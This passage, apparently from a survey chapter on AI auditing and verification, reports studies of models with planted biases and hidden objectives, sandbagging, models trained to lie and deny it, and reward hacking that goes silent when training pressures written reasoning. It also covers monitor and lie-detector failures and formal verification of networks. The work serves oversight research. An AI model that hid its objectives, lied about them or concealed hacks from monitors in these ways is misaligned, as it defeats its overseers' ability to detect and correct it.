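Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced accurate evidence when tested separately but did not make the agent more successful. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

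The agent often barely used the tool. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried text completion. When it could prefill the target's answer, it often supplied words the target would probably have written anyway. A helper closes this part of the gap by generating varied inputs automatically.

A tool can also draw the agent away from a better approach. Agents that read the Petri transcripts sent the target about a third as many messages as agents without them, and half of them spent their messages on ideas from the transcripts, such as self-preservation, that other agents almost never raised. Agents with the transcripts found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for plain conversation, but they found a concern for animal welfare in only 37 runs, compared with 60. When models were steered towards honesty, they often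 admitted to faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those faults.

An auditor can miss a behaviour even with good evidence of it. One group of models cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into their code. Sparse autoencoders found a directly relevant feature, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Checking for this kind of cheating is easy once someone has thought of it, but the agent had to pick that idea from a vast number of possibilities.

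A better investigator than Haiku 4.5, which dates from October 2025, might do more with the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. In later work, results still depend heavily on which flaw the model has. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to give biased answers to medical exam questions, favouring rheumatoid arthritis as a diagnosis for women, aggressive treatment for young patients, or low doses for Asian patients. An agent based on a newer open model audited 163 of these models. Three internal tools all helped it identify the racial bias, but steering towards honesty made it worse at identifying the age bias. Without such tools, it did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the patient's sex, age or race.

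Other researchers have tried to remove the noise before an auditor sees it. Most features in a new model also exist in other models and are of little interest. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, first describe four familiar models with one shared set of features, which they call an atlas. They then look at the part of a new model's activity that the atlas cannot account for:

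r = h − Dz

Here h is the new model's activity, z records how strongly each atlas feature responds to the text, and D converts z into the closest available estimate of h. A sparse autoencoder trained on the remainder r should pick out what is specific to the new model. Wu and Che planted objectives, such as promoting a fictional dessert brand, in two models with about 7 billion parameters. The planted objective ranked first among the features in all six runs, and intervening on the remainder stopped the behaviour. They also tried two standard methods on one of the models, and neither ranked the objective first. But a dessert brand is a conspicuous topic, and the small, narrow round of fine-tuning that Wu and Che used may also make an objective easier to find.

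### Planted flaws and flaws that arise by themselves

Researchers need to plant flaws in a model to count the flaws an audit misses, because if auditors find nothing in an ordinary model, nobody knows whether there was anything to find. But a planted flaw may be easier or harder to detect than a natural one. Julian Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves traces of that subject in its internal activity, even when the model is processing unrelated text. A model that developed an objective over months of varied training might have no such traces.

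In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much the method of planting a quirk matters. They chose three harmless quirks (false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions) and planted each one in small models by seven methods. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Otherwise, differences between the methods might simply have reflected stronger or weaker quirks.

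Six of the methods added a round of training to a finished model, as most earlier work had done. In the seventh, more realistic method, the researchers altered some of the data in the original preference training of OLMo 2, an open model whose developers published their whole process, so that the model learned the quirk along with everything else at that stage. They also trained new models on the flawed models' answers. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk.

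| How the model acquired its quirk | Quirk identified |
|---|---|
| Direct training, average | 41.1% |
| Direct training within the original preference stage | 10.8% |
| Answers of a model trained on demonstrations | 28.9% |
| Answers of a model trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Answers of a model trained with DPO | 5.6% |

Training a model to copy another model's answers may hide a quirk because the answers are written in that other model's ordinary style. Artificial documents and demonstrations have a distinct style, which can leave a trace in the trained model in addition to the quirk. Mixing in unrelated data, a common way to make planted flaws more realistic, had no consistent effect on the oracle's accuracy. In eight comparisons on OLMo models, accuracy fell substantially in two, rose in two and stayed about the same in four.

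The ranking of the other methods varied with the quirk and the base model, so a tool that does well on one model organism may not do well on others. The best results generally required comparing the model with a copy from before the quirk was planted. Someone auditing a commercial model for a natural flaw may have no version known to be free of it.

Wang and colleagues found that planting a flaw in a model can damage the rest of it. In one published set, models that used a hidden rule to decide whether to buy a car had learned to reply with a single yes or no, and some did so even when asked to explain the decision. Their written reasoning on mathematics problems was also easy to distinguish from the original model's. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of these models with direct preference optimization (DPO), which largely repaired the damage. Models that regained more of their general abilities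 also tended to have rules that became easier to recover with the logit lens.

Narrow training can thus make a flaw too easy to find, and damage to a model can make it too hard. The effect of damage also varies. Among the medical models with a racial bias, those that kept more of their medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, but among those with a gender bias, the models that kept more of their conversational ability revealed less.

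Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over supervised fine-tuning, followed by moving the model's parameters part of the way back to their original values:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

W₀ is the original parameters and W₁ is the parameters after the flaw is planted. With q = 0.8, one model with an age bias kept the bias at about full strength while the rest of its behaviour moved closer to normal. The repair takes little compute, but normal-looking behaviour is only a proxy for realism, and Wang and colleagues warn that researchers could over-optimize for that proxy.

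Both teams audited only flaws that had been planted deliberately. Szablewski and colleagues worked with models of about 1 billion parameters, and they expect flaws from earlier stages of training to be even harder to detect. The two studies show that the method of planting a flaw can change a tool's success severalfold. A sensible benchmark would therefore include many planting methods, as AuditBench does to some extent with its four.

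### Asking the model about itself

An auditor could also simply ask. Models can sometimes describe habits they acquired in fine-tuning, but their unaided descriptions are unreliable. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained models to give better ones. An adapter is a small set of changes to a model's parameters that developers can add or remove. The method has three steps:

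1. The researchers make hundreds of copies of a model M and plant a known behaviour in each. The change that plants behaviour i is Δ_i.
2. They train one further adapter, A, which is the same for every copy, to make each copy describe its own behaviour when asked.
3. They refine A with DPO, so that it favours accurate descriptions over invented ones.

The second step uses the imitation formula from ordinary fine-tuning:

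maximise Σ_i log p(description i | question, M + Δ_i + A)

Because A is the same for all the copies, it cannot store a single answer and has to draw on whatever differs between them. Even a very small adapter worked fairly well, which suggests that the models contain the information and need only a small change to report it.

On AuditBench, the agent found the planted behaviour in 59% of runs when it had the adapter. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best tool, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs. The adapter's lead could therefore be 6 points or only 1. Its range is a more convincing advantage. It also helped to expose models that answered harmful requests in cipher, even though none of its training examples involved codes. In 57.8% of attempts, one of five summary guesses correctly described what these models did, although the adapter's output never mentioned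 the cipher.

Shenoy and colleagues also tried the adapter on a copy of the model from Marks's auditing game. In its answers to 100 general questions, the model disclosed 16 of its 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. The objective behind these behaviours, scoring well with reward models, never appeared in the answers. The adapter had been trained on models with one main behaviour each, so its training included few examples of tracing several behaviours to a common cause. An auditor could still infer the objective from the 16 behaviours.

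False reports are a more serious limitation. When a model has none of the behaviours that the adapter was trained on, the adapter tends to describe one of them anyway. Shenoy and colleagues tested a version of the adapter on the two sandbagging models from Taylor's game, and 33.0% of the answers described sandbagging. For comparable models that did not sandbag, the figure was 15.8%. The difference is a real signal, which ten earlier methods had failed to find. But if one model in ten sandbagged and an auditor asked each model once, true reports would make up 3.3% of all answers and false ones 14.2%, so only about 19% of the reports of sandbagging would be correct. Asking many questions and comparing rates would help if the auditor knew the normal rate for models of that kind.

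The adapter is also weaker on behaviours a model had before adapter training began. Two AuditBench behaviours came up in 22% and 26% of answers when the researchers added them afterwards, but in only 8% and 10% when the starting model already had them. An objective that arose during a developer's main training run would already be in the starting model.

### Detecting lies

A lie detector might reveal when a model knows its objective but denies it. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement by a model that believes it to be false, so a model trained to call the sky green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. It might instead have come to believe the sky is green, or it might produce the words as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues examined seven existing families of model organisms and found little evidence that these models believed their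 supposed lies were false. Earlier detectors may therefore have failed on some of them because the models weren't lying.

The researchers built 13 of their own models, each with 27 billion parameters, that reasoned in writing before answering. One kind had a hidden assumption that its user was a woman. It used feminine forms when asked to translate a sentence about going to the bakery into French. When asked about the assumption directly, it wrote in its reasoning that the user was female and that it should deny this, then did so. The researchers kept only lies for which the written reasoning showed the hidden assumption.

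They compared these models with models that had simply been told to lie about trivia. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers judged honest, so random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector used | Instructed to lie | Trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
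| Internal activity when asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The third detector remained accurate (0.85) when the researchers gave the original model written instructions to keep the user's gender secret, so its decline seems to come from the training, not from the subject of the lie. The first two did poorly even when the model was following written instructions, so they may not detect this kind of lie at all.

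A fourth detector, a language model that read the written reasoning along with the answer, reached 0.82 on the trained models. This figure overstates the detector's performance because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Some bias of this kind is hard to avoid, since confirming a lie requires showing what the model secretly believes, which is already a form of lie detection.

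In a comparison of 31 models, all four detectors worked better on more capable models when the models were instructed to lie. Nobody has shown the same for lying that results from training, which matters more in an audit. Cooney and colleagues conclude that detectors might serve as one tool among several but are far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence. Even a perfect detector would miss a model that misdescribed its own objective without lying. There are also mathematical limits on how far training can make a model report what it knows.

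### Written reasoning as evidence

Reasoning models write out their steps before they answer, and monitors can search those steps for signs of an unintended objective. This works well when the model needs the steps to reach its answer. Arav Dhoot used 11 models from 6 families to replicate an experiment in which questions came with hints. The models often used simple hints without acknowledging them in their reasoning, but when a hint required computation to be useful, the rate of unacknowledged use was close to the baseline. A plan with many steps should therefore be easier to catch than a simple preference, such as a slight bias towards the user's opinion, that affects an answer without requiring intermediate steps.

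Developers can spoil this evidence by training on it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, describes a small training run, not part of any released model, in which the grading had put pressure on the model's written reasoning. Three things changed during the run:

- Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
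- Features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Silent hacks would have risen from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell only from about 89 to 80. A developer who counted suspicious words would have seen a large improvement while the model was cheating more often and a larger share of the cheating was silent. Any penalty on detected violations creates an incentive to avoid detection, and here that incentive affected the evidence itself.

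In a comparable run, the model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant after Google hid the reasoning from the grader. This supports the view that pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although two small runs cannot show how large the effect would be in a production model.

Avoiding such pressure keeps the reasoning more useful but does not guarantee that it will remain useful. Cooney and colleagues warn that monitoring may become harder if more capable models can better control what their reasoning shows. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has very strong control of this kind, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark for it did not yet exist.

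## Proving that a learned rule meets a requirement

Tests and audits sample a system's behaviour, so a fault can survive in any input that nobody tried. A proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. For a trained policy f, it establishes a statement of this form:

for every input x in region X, the output f(x) satisfies condition C

Take the car that computes its braking as 0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂, where x₁ stands for a red light and x₂ for brake lights ahead. An engineer might require braking of at least 0.9 whenever x₁ = 1, for any x₂ from 0 to 1. A verification program looks for a counterexample, meaning a value of x₂ for which 0.7 + 0.3x₂ is below 0.9. If it can show that none exists, it has proved that the rule meets the requirement. Here, any x₂ below 2/3 is a counterexample, including x₂ = 0, when the junction is empty. The engineer only had to state how the car should brake at a red light,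 and did not need to suspect that the brake lights ahead mattered.

### Searching a neural network for counterexamples

A network is harder to check than a single weighted sum because it also contains nonlinear units. The commonest kind is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes on positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Suppose a tiny network computes how hard to steer back when a car is x metres to the right of its lane's centre:

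y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

We want to prove that y never exceeds 1 when x lies between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2, but that bound is too loose. Splitting the problem into cases gives a tighter one. If x is positive, the second term is 0 and y = x, which is at most 1. If x is negative, the first term is 0 and y = −x, which is also at most 1.

The network is linear within each case, and standard methods solve linear problems quickly, but n units can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that the general problem is NP-complete, so a method that is fast on every network is very unlikely to exist. Their program avoids most of the cases. It lets units break the ReLU rule temporarily, repairs them one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times. As the search narrows the range of each unit's input,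 many units turn out to be always on or always off. After the program split on about 10% of the units, these ranges often determined whether each remaining unit was on or off.

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had trained 45 networks, totaling under 3 megabytes, to replace the original design's lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs, which can be active or inactive in about 10⁹⁰ combinations. Its inputs are five measurements, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and it scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn.

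Reluplex proved that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in specified situations with another aircraft directly ahead. For 41 networks, it also proved a limit on the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. It ran out of time on four others, and the checks of this second property took about four and a half days of computing in total. Reluplex also found an input on which one network disagreed with the lookup table. Engineers had seen that discrepancy in simulations and planned to retrain the network.

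### How large a network the tools can handle

Researchers compare verification tools in an annual contest. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that 8 teams competed on 25 sets of problems. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the 2026 contest had 13 tools and 30 sets. Three of those tools settled all 186 of the aircraft problems, including the ones Reluplex could not solve. They found a proof or a counterexample for each problem within the limit of 116 seconds.

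| Network in the 2026 contest | Parameters | Requirement | Result of the winning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 each | Ten properties of the advice | Settled 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Same class for all inputs in a small box | Settled 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to an image | Settled 123 of 200 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to chosen pixels | Settled 18 of 18 |

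The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The VGG-16 problems concern small regions around particular images, and in some problems only one pixel varies. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they use the same kind of architecture as language models, with curved functions that do not split into a few straight pieces. Their designers made them unusually shallow and narrow so that the verification tools might succeed.

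One other tool reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. It may not have actually outperformed the others, because the set's creators had removed most of the problems with counterexamples, so a false proof would rarely be detected. The organisers counted ten of the same tool's answers on other sets as wrong. The overall winner had one wrong answer, and the runner-up, which two researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, had none. Verification tools can have bugs, and rounding errors can also invalidate a proof, as Katz and colleagues acknowledged about their own tool. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

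These results are a long way from verifying a language model. In the sentence problems, a language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small classifier that takes that list as input. Each box contains the lists for several rewordings of one sentence. Even so, 662 of the 1,080 boxes contained a counterexample.

### Extracting a decision tree

If a network is too hard to verify, a developer can train a simpler policy to imitate it and verify that instead. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, did this with decision trees, using a method they call VIPER. The trained network acts as the teacher:

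1. The teacher plays, and the program records each state and the action the teacher chose.
2. The program fits a tree to a sample of these records.
3. The tree plays. For every state it reaches, the program adds the action the teacher would have taken, and then returns to step 2.

The third step matters because a small mistake by the tree can lead to states the teacher never visited. After a set number of rounds, the program keeps the best tree.

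Some mistakes cost much more than others, so the sample in step 2 favours critical states. The weight of a state s is:

weight(s) = V(s) − min over a of Q(s, a)

V(s) is the teacher's expected total reward from state s onwards, and Q(s, a) is its expected total reward if it takes action a first. On a clear road, the best action might be worth 100 and the worst 98, which gives a weight of 2. Just before a red light, the best action might still be worth 100 but the worst −100, which gives a weight of 200. A record of the state before the red light is then 100 times as likely to enter the sample.

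On the video game Pong, VIPER produced a decision tree with 769 nodes that won every point. Imitation without the weights needed 7,967 nodes to play as well. Bastani and colleagues then measured how far the state could change before the tree chose a different action, which took under 3 seconds per state. For a network playing the same game, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four states and had not finished the fifth after an hour.

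They proved a stronger property for a simplified Pong, in which a paddle keeps a ball from hitting the bottom of the screen. They wanted to show that a ball starting in the upper half always returns there within 40 steps, which would mean the player never loses. The extracted tree had 31 nodes and played 50 test games perfectly. The program still found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge, the paddle moves back and forth, and the ball gets past. Either adding one node to the tree or making the paddle slightly longer fixed this, and the proof then succeeded in under 5 seconds.

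### What the tree loses

The original network did not miss that ball, so extracting the tree had introduced the fault. Bastani and colleagues could not tell whether the network had faults of its own. A proof about the tree therefore does not guarantee anything about the network, so a developer who wants a guarantee has to deploy the tree.

The tree may also perform slightly worse than its teacher. On a simulated running robot, a tree with 9,757 nodes scored 4,014 and its teacher scored 4,189. A tree of that size is also hardly readable. A program can list the conditions behind any action a VIPER tree takes, but *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. Some of the size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees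 do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance.

The Pong tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, not the pixels. In a driverless car, a separate network would have to extract such quantities from the camera image, and the proof would not cover that network's errors.

Extraction preserves the teacher's objective, including any proxy in it. The CoinRun agent's second network predicted the most reward near the wall, so weighting a tree by such predictions would prioritize reaching the wall.

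### Blocking unsafe actions while the system runs

A shield is a program that checks each action a policy chooses and replaces any that would break a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes how to build one automatically from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "the car never enters the junction while the light is red". The shield needs only the policy's inputs and outputs, so it can work with a network too large to verify. In the paper's experiments, shielded agents performed at least as well as unshielded ones.

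The shield needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in which situations, because blocking the car at the stop line would be too late. A car travelling at v metres per second and braking at b metres per second squared needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 15 metres per second with b = 6, that is about 19 metres. On a wet road b might be 3, which doubles the distance to 37.5 metres. In the rain, a shield built for dry roads would let the car keep its speed 25 metres from a red light, when it could no longer stop in time. The shield also depends on a separate component to detect the light.

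Some rules can be enforced with hardly any model. In Shen's service-request task, a counter that refused requests above the limit would have prevented every violation of that limit. Nobody has a comparable test for whether an agent's report will mislead its reader. A shield also restricts a policy's actions without changing the goal it learned. The car that circles the ring road all night breaks no traffic rule, so a shield that enforces traffic rules would let it continue.

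### When the written property misses the intention

One of the aircraft properties shows the limit of all three methods. Katz and colleagues required that "clear of conflict" should never score worst among the five possible advisories when the other aircraft was distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may advise it again even though the other aircraft is far away.

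Here the requirement was stricter than what people wanted, and they noticed because of the counterexamples. When a requirement is too weak, the program reports a proof, so there is no counterexample to alert them. The proof shows only that the policy meets the written property. Designers still have to judge whether that property captures what they intended, which is the same problem they face when they write a reward function.

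The region of inputs is often the hard part to write. No formula picks out all camera images that contain a cyclist, so many of the contest's problems concern small changes to a given image. One set of problems instead uses a network that generates road images from five numbers, including the distance to a vehicle ahead. The tools check whether another network estimates the distance correctly from every generated image in a range. The winner found proofs for 8 of these 21 problems and counterexamples for 12. These proofs cover only images the generator can produce.

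### Training a system to report what people cannot check

When an intention concerns facts that developers cannot observe, they cannot write a checkable condition for it. They might instead train a system to say honestly what it believes. Finding a training method that reliably does this is called eliciting latent knowledge. Friedl and colleagues use a definition in which an answer is honest if it gives the value the system considers most probable, and truthful if it gives the actual value. A capable enough system with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so rewarding true answers seems like a good way to teach honesty.

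Graders reward answers they believe to be true, whether or not those answers are true. For example, an engineer training a model to say whether programs are correct might make no grading mistakes during training, but would miss faults subtler than the ones that came up there.

| Program | Actual state | Engineer's verdict | Honest answer | Answer that predicts the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fault, seen in training | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty | Faulty |
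| Subtle fault, seen only later | Faulty | Correct | Faulty | Correct |

Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity. Let S be the set of situations available for training, U the intended goal and Ũ another goal. Training is ambiguous between the two when:

for every situation σ in S, the best policies for U = the best policies for Ũ

This is another case of non-identifiable reward functions, because the intended goal and the goal of matching the grader's opinion can fit the training data equally well. The main theorem assumes a grader who is always right in training but wrong in some situation outside it. If the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others, it may produce one that predicts the grader's opinion instead of an honest one.

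A companion theorem covers graders who make mistakes in training. If the system can learn to predict those mistakes, every optimal system gives the answers the grader will accept, even when it believes something else. The theorem also assumes that the system makes a single kind of decision, that the best policy depends on the situation, and that the system's answers affect nothing except its reward. Advice that people act on would violate the last assumption.

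Both theorems also assume that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, and that the system is right about what it directly observes. Without the first assumption, honesty would probably be harder to obtain, since the system might have no belief that corresponds to the question.

The main theorem relies mostly on indifference, which Friedl and colleagues define partly by what developers know, in that training could produce either system as far as they can tell. Actual training favours some rules over others, as it favoured shape over colour in the maze agents. The theorem does not give the probability that training will produce the dishonest system, so it rules out a guarantee against that outcome but still allows good evidence against it.

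Developers can try to avoid the conditions by making the grader's mistakes unpredictable. If an engineer misjudges a random 10% of programs, the system's best prediction of the verdict is still its honest answer. But an engineer who always misses one kind of fault teaches the system to approve that fault. Developers can also give the grader better information, for example by planting subtle faults in programs so that they know the right answer in advance. This makes training less ambiguous, but the main theorem still applies if the grader would be wrong in other cases.

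The most direct way around this problem is to stop relying on behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback, so that training could favour a system whose answers match its internal beliefs. Those methods would have to be far more accurate than Cooney and colleagues' lie detectors, and training on their results would create the same incentive to avoid detection as training on any other monitor.
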